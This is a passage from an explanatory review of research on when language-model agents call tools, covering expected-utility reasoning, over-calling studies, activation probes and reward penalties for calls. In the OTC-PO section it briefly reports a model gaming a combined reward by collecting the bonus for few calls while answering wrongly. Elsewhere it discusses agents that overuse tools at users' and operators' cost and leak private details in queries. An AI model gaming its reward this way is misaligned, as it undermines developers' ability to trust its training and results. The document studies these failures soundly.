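Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS's 500 paragraphs into three bands by score: up to 0.1, above 0.1 and up to 0.9, and above 0.9. The model needed help with the 350 paragraphs in the lower two bands, and searching moved 154 of them (44%) to a higher band. Searching also moved 48 of the 150 already good paragraphs (32%) to a lower band.

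"Sky Blue" was one of their example subjects for which searching lowered the score. Without searching, GPT-OSS described the colour and scored 1. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a paragraph based on those pages scored 0.58.

Part of this pattern could be chance. A paragraph in the top band can only stay there or fall, and some will be there because of a lucky answer or a generous judge. If scores vary between runs, some of the best will fall and some of the worst will rise even if the tool has no effect. Repeating the runs without a tool would show how much of the movement is chance. Chance can't explain everything, because searching also raised the average from 0.61 to 0.76.

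GPT-OSS was more likely to search when searching would help. In a repeat of the experiment with the Perplexity search engine, it searched for 144 subjects, and searching improved its paragraphs on 79 of them (55%). It didn't search for the other 356, where searching would have improved 94 paragraphs (26%).

### Choosing under a budget

In Wu and colleagues' experiment with a $10,000 budget, most models searched less as the price of a search rose, but they still exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the budget, followed by GPT-OSS. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even at prices above $50. When the instructions gave the price and the number of calls so far, but left the model to work out how many more it could afford, every model failed to control its spending.

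The models also used their calls on the wrong subjects. GPT-OSS, Llama and Mistral could sometimes identify the most valuable search, but their choices got worse as the budget grew.

This comparison is harsh, because the models saw one subject at a time. The optimum comes from ranking all 500 gains after the fact, while Wu and colleagues counted only the first calls each model made, up to the limit. A model that tries to search for almost everything therefore uses its allowed calls on whichever subjects come first. With a limit of 40%, Qwen3-30B-IT scored 0.74, the same as random choice would give.

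### What hindsight overstates

On the paragraphs, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 when it decided for itself whether to call a tool and 0.94 with the choices that were best in hindsight. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this kind of gap to models misjudging need and utility, but a gap can exist even without misjudgment.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of being right whether or not it calls a tool, and the two results are independent. Both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the hindsight optimum is 96%. Nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, so no policy can score more than 80%, and the gap of 16 percentage points is unavoidable.

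More generally, if the agent is right with probability p alone and q with the tool, and the results are independent, the hindsight optimum is:

p + q − pq

This exceeds the better option by the smaller probability times one minus the larger.

Real results are rarely independent, because some questions are hard with or without a tool, but a large gap can still be unavoidable. On the short facts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 alone and 0.57 with compulsory searching, and its hindsight optimum was 0.76. Suppose it always gets 27% of the questions right, always gets 13% wrong, and on the other 60% is right with a probability of about 0.63 alone and 0.50 with a search, independently. These assumptions produce exactly the three observed scores:

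- Alone: 0.27 + 0.60 × 0.633 = 0.65
- With a search: 0.27 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.57
- In hindsight: 0.27 + 0.60 × (1 − 0.367 × 0.50) = 0.76

Under these assumptions, searching never helps on average, and the best policy is to answer every question without searching, which scores 0.65. GPT-5.5 scored 0.66 while searching for 49% of the questions. Random searching at that rate would have scored about 0.61, so the model probably had some useful information about when to search, and its avoidable error is somewhere between zero and the full gap.

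Wu and colleagues do describe the optimum as an upper bound rather than a policy anyone could use. A researcher could get a fairer target by running each option several times on each task, picking the better option from half of the runs and scoring it on the other half. In the 80% example, this method gives 0.80.

The open models ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers, so repeated runs would often give the same result. But a result can be repeatable even when an agent can't predict it. A search engine might return the football club every time for "Sky Blue", but an agent that has never run that search has little reason to expect it.

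### Whether a call expresses a belief

Wu and colleagues take a tool call as a sign that the model expects the tool to help, and they call this expectation perceived utility. This assumes that models call tools because they expect a benefit, which is part of what the experiment should test. A model might correctly expect no benefit and still call the tool out of habit from training. Wu and colleagues would have to count that call as a misjudgment of the tool.

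They also asked each model whether it needed help, without mentioning a particular tool. GPT-OSS mostly called the tool when it had said it needed help, GPT-5.5 sometimes called it after saying it didn't, and Llama's answers had little relation to whether it called the tool. Small changes to the question's wording noticeably changed the answers. The questions also asked about need rather than gain. To measure a model's belief about gain, a researcher would have to ask for its chance of being right with the tool and its chance without it.

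Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, separate judgment from behaviour more directly. They tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks, some of which required tools, some of which didn't, and some of which had parts of both kinds. They first asked each model to list the tools it would need, without letting it use any. Then they let it do the task however it liked. On the 398 tasks that required no tools, such as translation and summarising, the results included:

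| Model | Said it needed no tool | Used no tool | Passed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with reasoning) | 45% | 14% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 17% | 83% |

In 45% of these tasks, GPT-5.5 correctly reported that it needed no tool and then used one anyway. This suggests that its calls don't simply reflect its beliefs about whether it needs a tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* describes a similar mismatch after the call. Models that relied on corrupted results sometimes questioned them in their reasoning, or even wrote out the correct answer.

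Some models had the opposite problem on the 310 tasks that required tools. GPT-5 identified the right tools but failed to use the right set on 21% of these tasks, and one version of Qwen3-235B did so on 44%. Reasoning before acting reduced that rate to 4% for Qwen3-235B. A general instruction to call tools less often would therefore reduce some errors but increase others.

Li, Yue and colleagues depart from the calling rule by counting any tool call as overuse if the task requires no tools. Claude used tools on 86% of these tasks and passed 96%, while GPT-5 used them on 41% and passed 61%. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the calls helped. But if they helped enough to justify the resources they used, Claude was right to make them. Only a comparison of the same model with and without tools could show whether they did.

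The newest models in these two studies are GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may be better at judging when a call will help. But newer models are not always better at avoiding unnecessary calls. GPT-5.5 used tools on more of the tasks that didn't require them than GPT-5 did.

### The outcome that nobody sees

An agent in ordinary use can't easily learn from its own mistakes about when to call a tool, because each run shows the result either with the call or without it. Statisticians call the missing result the counterfactual outcome.

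*ToolGate* tries to work around this problem for agents that answer questions about images with tools such as text readers and object detectors. Its researchers asked an agent for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. The agent's answer changed from wrong to right after 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong after 9.9%. It stayed right or stayed wrong after the other 78.3%.

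These figures measure the immediate effect of a call, which can differ from its eventual value. For example, a call that reveals the first of two hidden bits leaves the answer unchanged but makes the next call useful. The filter in *ToolGate* was trained to approve a call only if it immediately corrected an answer in a run that ended in success, so all such preparatory calls were labelled useless in its training data. The filter still cut token costs to between 64% and 69% of the original while average accuracy held steady. When it was trained on runs from the same kinds of task, accuracy rose by 1.65 points on one model.

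Another approach saves the agent's state before a decision and continues from there in several ways. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller trained this way to predict each action's chance of success, cost and risk of a critical error. The controller combines the three into a utility and picks the action with the highest utility. Even fairly accurate predictions may lead to the wrong choice when the utilities are close. If two actions have true utilities of 0.80 and 0.78, an error of 0.03 in either estimate can reverse the choice.

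Training on such comparisons reduces wasted calls but does not eliminate them. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) presents CounterCredit, a method that rewards a model for zooming in on part of an image only when it needed the closer view and used it. On one benchmark, 31.4% of the CounterCredit-trained model's calls were spurious, compared with 40.7% for a model trained with the same tool and starting data but rewarded only for correct answers.

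Replaying a decision requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible with a real customer. The developer of a live system could instead decide at random whether to make a small share of harmless calls. The developer could then estimate the average gain from calling the tool for each type of question, but not the gain for a particular question.

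### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

Many systems step in whenever the agent seems unsure, without estimating how much the help would gain. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *From Uncertainty to Action*, using about 82,000 replays of 1,864 runs by two agents, built on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. The agents wrote code to operate apps, did simulated household chores and shopped online. At every step before the last, the researchers tried four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, feedback from a critic, an action written by a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. They then let each run continue to the end.

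In the app tasks, 14 measures of uncertainty together were moderately good at predicting which runs would fail. Given one failed run and one successful run, they ranked the failed one as riskier up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much worse at predicting which steps would benefit from advice. One of the best measures for this was the model's own estimate of whether its step was correct, but its correlation with the actual benefit was typically only 0.15. That estimate was also among the worst measures for identifying failing runs.

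The reason is the same as for need and gain. An agent with a 90% chance of failing may fail even with help, while another with a 40% chance may need only one fact to succeed. Help can also do harm. When given at a random step of a successful run, it lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Some of that loss may come from the replay, if an agent that succeeded once would sometimes fail on a second attempt even without help.

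Li, Duan and colleagues then trained a system to predict the benefit of help from all the measures together, with a limit on how many successful runs it could disturb. It improved on the unaided agent in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average, and beat the best existing uncertainty-based method in 11 of them. Uncertainty is therefore useful for deciding when to help, but a system has to learn how it relates to the benefit of helping.

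### Reading need from a model's internal activity

As it processes a question, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict need and gain from these numbers in the six open models. To compare the predictions, they used a measure called AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Averaged over the six models, the results for the search tasks were:

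| Task | Need | Gain | Gain, with a description of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| User questions | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Short facts | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Need was easier to predict, but the advantage was small except on the paragraphs. Describing the tool didn't help much, presumably because a description of a search engine reveals little about what it will return for a particular query.

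Using the predicted need to decide when to search worked well where searching generally helped. On the paragraphs, where Mistral never searched on its own, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. On the user questions, the same method raised GPT-OSS's search rate from 38% to 68%, and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.50. GPT-OSS often needed help with these questions, but the search engine was a poor source of it. Under a budget, the predictors also chose better than most models did, but they had the advantage of ranking all the tasks before making any calls.

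Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, got much higher figures for need. They used a simple statistical model to predict whether a language model would fail without a tool, based on its activations before it had written anything. The AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 in six Qwen3 and Llama models. The tasks came in three grades of difficulty, from adding small numbers to multiplying in the trillions, and from naming the capital of France to answering questions about invented places.

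The language models made poor use of this information. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues tried starting each reply with a sentence that matched the prediction, such as one saying that the model could solve the task directly. This reduced the number of calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points. The loss in accuracy ranged from less than one point for a small Qwen3 model to about ten for Llama 3.1 8B. At about 0.76 calls per task, the small Qwen3 model was also more accurate with this method (90.4%) than when it was asked whether it could do the task alone (87.1%).

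The evidence doesn't fully support the claim that models "already know". The statistical model may partly be detecting features of the question, such as very long numbers, that anyone could use to predict failure. Sun and colleagues tested this by training another version only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. It usually did somewhat worse at similar numbers of calls, but they accept that surface difficulty may still play a part. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) adds that information in a model's activations need not affect what the model does. The activations in Sun and colleagues' study also show only whether the model needs a tool. Their tools were dependable, so calls mostly helped when the model needed them, but a search engine can return irrelevant results even when the model needs to search.

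### A default towards calling

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the decision inside the model. They wrote pairs of programming requests that differed in a single verb, and kept only the pairs where the verb changed whether Qwen3-8B called a tool or replied in text. For example, the model called a tool when asked to "write" some code and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it.

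They then copied the model's activations from one request to the other, at one place about two-thirds of the way through the model. Copying from "write" to "discuss" produced a tool call every time. Adding the average difference between the two sets of activations, which they call the tool-call vector, caused calls, and subtracting it prevented them. The vector also worked for web searches, database queries and emails. In long customer service conversations, adding it produced calls in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, while subtracting it prevented 37% of calls. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers found similar vectors in six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families.

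The model called tools by default, but some requests suppressed this tendency. With the full set of instructions, the probability of a call was 0.85 for a neutrally worded task and 0.004 for a request for analysis. The default came mainly from the part of the instructions that shows how to format a call. Without that part, the probability was almost zero for both kinds of request, and with only that part, it was close to 1 for both. Verbs such as "discuss" activated internal features that worked against the default. When Gong and colleagues disabled five of these features, the model called a tool for 25.5% of the requests for analysis.

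Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a related bias in *To Call or Not to Call: Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents*, which shares its main title with Wu and colleagues' paper. They studied six small models and measured how strongly each one's activations favoured calling over not calling. If m is the difference between the two, the probability of a call was well described by:

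P(call) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βm + β₀))

When the two sides are equally strong, m is zero, and a model with no bias would call half the time. β₀ was positive in all six models, so they called more than half the time when m was zero. Cancelling β₀ made five of them 4 to 17 percentage points more accurate on requests where they shouldn't have called, with little loss of accuracy on the other requests.

### Does this count as weighing gains and costs?

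A default towards calling can be rational. Suppose an agent loses 0.50 in utility when it misses a useful call and 0.05 when it makes a useless one. It should call whenever the probability that a call is useful exceeds 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 0.09. When the evidence is evenly balanced, it should call every time, and a researcher would observe a positive β₀. The zero point in Shi and colleagues' formula also depends on how they measured the two sides, and equal activation doesn't necessarily mean equally strong evidence.

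It also doesn't matter that a single vector controls the decision, because an agent that followed the calling rule perfectly would also have to reduce everything to one number, the gain minus the cost, and call if it was positive. Expected utility theory sets conditions only on choices, whatever mechanism produces them.

A model weighs gains and costs if it responds correctly when they change. Even if the request stays the same, it should call a tool less often when the tool gets worse, the price rises, or the answer matters less. As the price rises, it should first drop the calls with the smallest gains, and it should make them again if the stakes rise enough. Gong and colleagues instead changed the request, asking the model to discuss code rather than write it. This changes what the user wants, so the model may have been right to respond differently. They also didn't test whether any of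 the calls were useful.

When Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, the average number of calls per task fell by 0.55 on easy tasks and 0.35 on hard ones. The models rightly cut more calls on the easy tasks, but they also skipped many calls they needed on the hard tasks, where accuracy fell by 11 points. Telling them to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* similarly concludes that stricter prompts change how often a model calls tools overall, without targeting the calls that need correcting.

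Even this leaves some doubt, because "expensive" doesn't specify a price. If a call cost more than a right answer was worth, the models would have been right to give up calls on hard tasks too. To test whether they weigh gains against costs, researchers would have to state the price, the tool's accuracy and the value of a right answer, and vary each separately on the same questions.

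## What is maximised, and for whom

The calling rule compares a gain with a cost, taking the value of each outcome as given. For a language model, nobody writes those values down in full. Developers train the model with a reward, a number that a program calculates for each attempt at a task, and researchers judge it by a benchmark score. Both usually count right answers and little else. An agent can therefore follow the rule perfectly, as measured by its reward, and still make calls that its users wouldn't want.

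### Toolformer's filter

An early system measured gain in a different way. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, used the task that every language model learns first, which is to predict the next token of a text. They taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to call five tools, in four steps:

1. The model read ordinary web text and proposed places where a call might help. If a sentence said that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, had passed a test, the model could insert a calculator call just before the percentage.
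2. Software ran the proposed calls.
3. A filter kept a call only if seeing its result made the next few tokens easier to predict, by at least a set margin.
4. The researchers trained the model on the texts with the surviving calls in place.

The filter uses the model's loss, L, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next, averaged with more weight on the nearest ones. It keeps a call if:

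L(without the result) − L(with the result) ≥ τ

This has the same form as the calling rule, with τ as the cost. If the logarithms are natural ones, a τ of 1 means that the result must multiply the typical probability of the next tokens by about 2.7. The margin makes a large difference to how many examples survive:

| Tool | Examples at τ = 0.5 | Share of these left at τ = 1 | Share left at τ = 2 |
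|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | about 207,000 | 29% | 7% |
| Calendar | about 62,000 | 33% | 5% |
| Question answering | about 52,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Calculator | about 3,700 | 27% | 4% |
| Translation | about 3,200 | 33% | 7% |

Schick and colleagues chose τ for each tool so that enough examples would remain, so it doesn't reflect what the tool costs to run. They also made the finished model more likely to call a tool by having it start a call whenever the call marker was among its ten most likely next tokens. On a test of filling in missing facts, the model used the question-answering tool 98.1% of the time.

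Predicting text is an imperfect stand-in for helping a user. If a web page names a company's former chief executive, a lookup that returns the current one makes the page harder to predict, so the filter discards a call that a user would have wanted.

### When overuse is the best policy

Most later work trains agents by reinforcement learning and rewards right answers. As Zeng and colleagues point out, this sets the cost weight, λ, to zero, which can make overuse the best policy. Suppose an agent can search up to five times, and each search costs its user 0.05:

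| Searches | Chance of being right (the reward) | Value to the user after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 0.905 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.910 | 0.710 |
| 5 | 0.911 | 0.661 |

The user would want one search per question, but the reward is highest with five. Over 1,000 questions, an agent that maximises the reward gets 61 more answers right than one that searches once, but it makes 4,000 more searches, which cost 200 units. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the agent already maximises the reward it was given, so somebody has to change the reward.

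However, a missing cost can't explain every needless call, because a call that lowers accuracy is a mistake even if calls have no cost. Rewarding accuracy also doesn't always increase the number of calls. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that an image-reading model's calls fell from about 0.63 per task to between 0.10 and 0.12 during reinforcement learning, and suggests that the reward implicitly discouraged unnecessary calls.

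### How much models overuse a code interpreter

Zeng and colleagues looked for both kinds of overuse. They gave 16 models school arithmetic problems, with and without a Python interpreter, and called a problem easy for a model if it got at least half of eight unaided attempts right:

| Models | Easy problems: alone, then with the tool | Hard problems: alone, then with the tool | Calls per easy and per hard problem |
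|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models | 93.2%, 86.4% | 16.4%, 46.0% | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Four trained to use tools by reinforcement learning | 93.2%, 89.9% | 18.3%, 29.1% | 1.42, 1.57 |
| Six other open models | 95.8%, 81.3% | 14.1%, 15.6% | 0.86, 0.93 |

The models called the tool almost as often on easy problems as on hard ones. The changes in accuracy are probably somewhat exaggerated, because a few lucky or unlucky attempts can determine whether a problem is classed as easy or hard.

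A second experiment largely avoids this problem because it uses Zeng and colleagues' 1,024 unaided attempts per question. It also covers the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The number of calls hardly depended on how well a model could do alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it almost always solved unaided, but often made none on the hardest ones. For three of the weaker models, the tool lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty.

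Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge their own knowledge. This is plausible for the hard problems, where a model that skips a useful call loses reward. On the easy problems, a model could correctly estimate that it doesn't need the tool and call it anyway, because its training never penalised calls.

Researchers tracked three models during training that rewarded only correct answers. In a model with 7 billion parameters, tool calls per AIME problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. The same training raised its score on the 2024 problems from 10% to 40%, so the increase in calls doesn't prove waste. Changing the reward and checking whether accuracy holds gives better evidence.

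### Two remedies

In the first remedy, Zeng and colleagues trained models to prefer a solution with at most one tool call over a solution to the same problem with many. On the mixed set of problems, this training reduced calls by 82.8% and raised accuracy by 3% for ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use tools. For Qwen3-8B, calls fell by 22.7% and accuracy rose by 1%.

The second remedy adds a cost to the reward. A right answer earns 1 minus 0.05 per call, a wrong one earns −1, and the right answer with the fewest calls, out of 32 attempts, counts as the ideal and earns the full 1. Leaving that exception aside, an agent with a 0.70 chance of being right alone should make one call if it raises the chance above about 0.72. Even this small charge had a large effect. By Zeng and colleagues' figures, calls fell by 66.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter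 one, although the rounded results below imply about 58% for the second. Each cell gives accuracy, with calls per problem in brackets:

| Model and training | School arithmetic | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, right answers only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, with a charge for calls | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, right answers only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
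| 32B, with a charge for calls | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen3-8B, before preference training | 86.1% (2.2) | 43.3% (1.9) | 26.7% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-8B, after preference training | 89.6% (1.6) | 33.3% (1.4) | 33.3% (1.5) |
| ReTool-32B, before preference training | 87.3% (2.5) | 50.0% (3.1) | 36.7% (3.1) |
| ReTool-32B, after preference training | 94.2% (0.5) | 53.3% (1.2) | 43.3% (2.5) |

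With the charge, average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by about 0.6 for the larger, so most of the extra calls had added little or nothing to accuracy. The largest drop was 10 points, for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, but that test has only 30 problems, so the drop is about three problems.

The size of the reduction may depend on details of the training. When Zeng and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem and their randomness, three versions of the 7B model still averaged 4.7 to 5.1 calls, against 5.1 with the original reward. All the experiments also use code for mathematics, where a model can in principle work everything out itself. They provide little evidence about search engines, which can supply facts the model doesn't have.

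### Teaching a model what it knows

Other researchers have tried to teach models when they need a tool, instead of penalising every call. For *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) wrote over 3,000 questions that each mix parts a model can handle with parts it can't. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which ones needed a tool, and wrote a reason for each decision. They then trained five models on these worked examples. Tool calls fell by 24% on average, and performance rose by a relative 37%, mostly because the models improved a lot on vague requests.

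The results for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, show how much the effect depended on the task:

| Task | Calls before | Calls after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.93 | 0.88 | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| Facts that change over time | 2.05 | 1.05 | 56.0% | 67.0% |
| Vague requests (most important missing details recovered) | 3.77 | 3.80 | 54.8% | 81.4% |

On the vague requests, the useful tool was asking the user a question, and three of the five models learned to make noticeably more calls. GPT-4o, without this training, made only 1.17 calls per request, although each request lacked two to four details. One model, Mistral Small, fell from 76.0% to 69.8% in mathematics as its calls halved.

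A fixed set of examples can't reflect which questions each model can answer unaided, or adjust as the model learns. Chen and colleagues therefore have the model try each question with and without its search tool throughout training. If it succeeds only with the tool, they train it to imitate the successful attempt that used the fewest calls. If it succeeds without the tool, they train it to imitate that attempt instead. If it fails both ways, it learns only from the ordinary reward. On seven sets of questions, this raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy by 1.85 points on average and reduced its calls by 18%, compared with rewarding right answers alone.

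Without the examples of necessary calls, accuracy on questions that require several facts fell from 46.9% to 43.6%, below the 45.4% from the ordinary reward. The method can still discourage useful calls, because one lucky success without the tool is enough for the model to learn to answer alone.

### Rewarding the fewest calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More ! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced a method called OTC-PO that changes the reward itself. In one version, n is the smallest number of calls in any successful attempt at a question, and an attempt with m calls earns:

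sin(π × m / (m + n)) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

When n is 1, a right answer earns 1.00 with one call, 0.87 with two and 0.71 with three. A separate formula covers questions the model has answered without any calls. The researchers multiply the two parts of the reward because, when they added them, the model learned to collect the bonus for making few calls even when its answers were wrong.

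Another version of OTC-PO cut a 7-billion-parameter model's searches on one set of factual questions by 68.3%, from 3.28 to 1.04, while accuracy fell only from 44.9% to 44.6%. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell more, from 40.3% to 35.5%.

The formula can also discourage calls that are worth making. Suppose one search gives an agent a 0.65 chance of being right and three searches give it 0.90. After the discount, three searches are worth 0.71 × 0.90 = 0.64, so the agent should stop at one. This may be why OTC-PO did worse when Chen and colleagues tested it on questions that require several facts. They describe the loss of accuracy as severe, but whether it was worth accepting depends on the price of a call. The last column here charges 0.05 per call, with a right answer worth 1:

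| Model | Training | Accuracy | Calls | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Right answers only | 45.4% | 3.16 | 0.296 |
| | OTC-PO | 41.3% | 2.06 | 0.310 |
| | Chen and colleagues' method | 46.8% | 2.60 | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right answers only | 43.2% | 3.77 | 0.243 |
| | OTC-PO | 40.7% | 1.56 | 0.329 |
| | Chen and colleagues' method | 45.2% | 2.94 | 0.305 |

At this cost per call, OTC-PO beats the ordinary reward for both models and is the best of the three for the larger one. If the cost per call is below about 0.03, Chen and colleagues' method is best for both.

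Wang and colleagues also propose a measure called tool productivity, the number of right answers divided by the number of calls. It is a poor objective because it rewards an agent for avoiding calls, whatever a right answer is worth. In the report's basic example, an agent that calls the tool on all 1,000 questions gets 850 right, for a productivity of 0.85. An agent that calls it on only 10 gets about 701 right, for a productivity of about 70, but its net value is 99 units lower.

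### Why a large penalty produces too few calls

By the calling rule, too large a charge makes it best to skip useful calls. The usual training method adds a complication, because it scores each attempt relative to others at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue that a single combined reward then fails whether the charge is small or large. Take four attempts at one question:

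| Attempt | Reward at 0.05 per call | Relative score | Reward at 0.50 per call | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no calls | 1.0 | 1.09 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Right, two calls | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, no calls | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, two calls | −0.1 | −1.09 | −1 | −1.41 |

With the small penalty, a correct answer adds about ten times as much to the reward as avoiding two calls, so the model learns little about making fewer calls. With the large one, a correct answer with two calls scores the same as a wrong answer with none, so the reward gives the model no incentive to solve a hard question that requires two calls.

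Yan and colleagues instead calculate separate scores for accuracy and economy, and compare economy only among the right answers. Their image-reading model went from using tools 98% of the time to 2%, and became more accurate. Its accuracy still depended on the weight given to economy, averaging 75.4% across five tests with a weight of zero, 76.5% at 0.10, 77.7% at 0.15 and 75.8% at 0.20.

Sun and colleagues found that each skipped call reduces accuracy most on hard tasks, so a penalty on calls that ignores difficulty does the most damage there. Some newer methods therefore adjust the penalty to the difficulty of the question. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that this cut calls by 44.4% on AIME 2024 while raising accuracy by 6.6 points. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also adjusts penalties for difficulty, and reports a smaller reduction in calls for smaller models, which had fewer redundant calls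 to remove.

*CARE-PO* sets a budget of calls for each training task in advance, so that each call is penalised less on a task that needs many. It also penalises the model for failing to find the necessary evidence, so the model can't avoid penalties by never looking. The reward for making fewer calls can change the value of an attempt by at most half, and partial credit is limited so that a failure never scores higher than a success.

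### What accuracy leaves out

All these methods treat right answers as equally good and wrong answers as equally bad. A user may care about other things, such as whether they can check the answer.

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time with or without a search, but a search lets it link to its source. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer that the user relies on is worth −1, and a wrong answer that the user catches is worth 0. Without the link, the user catches no mistakes and the expected value is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If the link helps the user catch half the mistakes, the expected value rises to 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The search therefore adds 0.05, before any deduction for making the call. A reward that counts only right answers is the same with or without the search, so any penalty for calls trains the model not to search.

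Some methods would penalise the search directly. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a second model judge each call and subtracts from the reward if a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. This does not penalise calls that the answer depends on, but it would penalise a search made only to give the user a source.

Accuracy scores also depend on the age of the answer key. If the key is two years old and a company has changed leaders since, an agent gets full marks for remembering the old leader and loses them for looking up the current one. Developers can reduce this problem by updating the key, but they would have to do so every time a fact changes.

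Privacy is harder to include because the harm rarely occurs during training. A search for a drug's side effects may return the same page whether or not the query includes the patient's name, but including the name reveals to the search company who is taking the drug. Training questions usually contain no real secrets, so a model can learn to put everything it knows into its queries without losing reward.

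Expected utility theory can account for all of these concerns, because a utility function can include anything the chooser cares about. The practical difficulty is that somebody has to measure each concern and decide how much it counts. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) partly addresses this with a reward that balances correctness, efficiency and the user's preferences.

### Whose utility counts

A tool call affects several people. The user waits for the result, the operator (the business running the agent) pays for it, and the tool's owner has to handle the request. It can also affect people outside the exchange, such as someone whose personal details the agent looks up.

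Suppose a call raises the chance of a right answer from 0.80 to 0.90. A right answer is worth $1.00 to the user, and $0.10 to the operator because satisfied users come back. The user's wait costs 5 cents and the operator pays a fee of 2 cents. The agent also reads a page on a small website, whose owner spends half a cent serving it and earns nothing. In cents:

| Party | Expected gain | Cost | Net |
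|---|---|---|---|
| User | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Operator | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Website owner | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| All three | 11 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

The agent should make the call if it acts for the user, or for the user, operator and website owner together, but not if it acts for the operator or the website owner alone. The call is worth making when the gain in accuracy, here 0.10, exceeds λ, the cost of a call as a share of what a right answer is worth. λ is 0.05 for the user (5 cents out of $1.00), 0.20 for the operator (2 cents out of 10) and about 0.07 for all three (7.5 cents out of 110). A right answer is worth nothing to the website owner, so no finite λ is high enough to represent their cost.

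In this example, setting λ to 0.20 counts the operator's interests and ignores the user's, though the engineer who sets it may think of it as a technical setting. Many of the training methods count calls, which hides this even more. A paid search and a question to the user each count as one call, although the search costs the operator money and the question takes the user's time.

One reply is that every policy involves this choice, even if it never mentions λ. An agent that searches on 40% of questions in effect decides how much of the user's time and the operator's money to spend, even if nobody intended that. If it picks the searches with the largest gains, the smallest gain it accepts shows roughly what λ it is using. Stating λ at least lets people question and change it.

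This is a good argument for stating λ, but readers can't tell from a single number whose losses it includes. An operator could publish a λ of 0.07 without mentioning the website owner, whose losses contribute less than 0.005 to it. Publishing a separate amount for each party would be more informative, but adding the amounts requires a judgment that the theory doesn't supply. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof gives each person a utility function with an arbitrary unit, so it provides no way to weigh one person's utility against another's. Converting everything into money provides a common unit, but it counts a wealthy user's wait for more than a poor user's if the wealthy user would pay more to avoid it.

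It also matters who sets λ, and when. A developer who trains a model with one fixed penalty per call chooses for every business and user that comes later. *CARE-PO* treats the penalty as a choice for whoever deploys the model. It trains with three penalties, for instructions tagged low-effort, tagged high-effort and untagged. Once the model is in use, the tag selects low or high effort. On GAIA, a set of long tasks that require several tools, five of the six combinations of model size and effort succeeded more often than the original model and made fewer calls. But the tag doesn't settle whose costs count. If the operator pays for the calls and the user chooses the tag, the user has no reason to choose low effort except to save time. If the operator chooses, the user may get a worse answer without knowing that a better one was available for 2 cents.

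## Calls that change the world and calls that need permission

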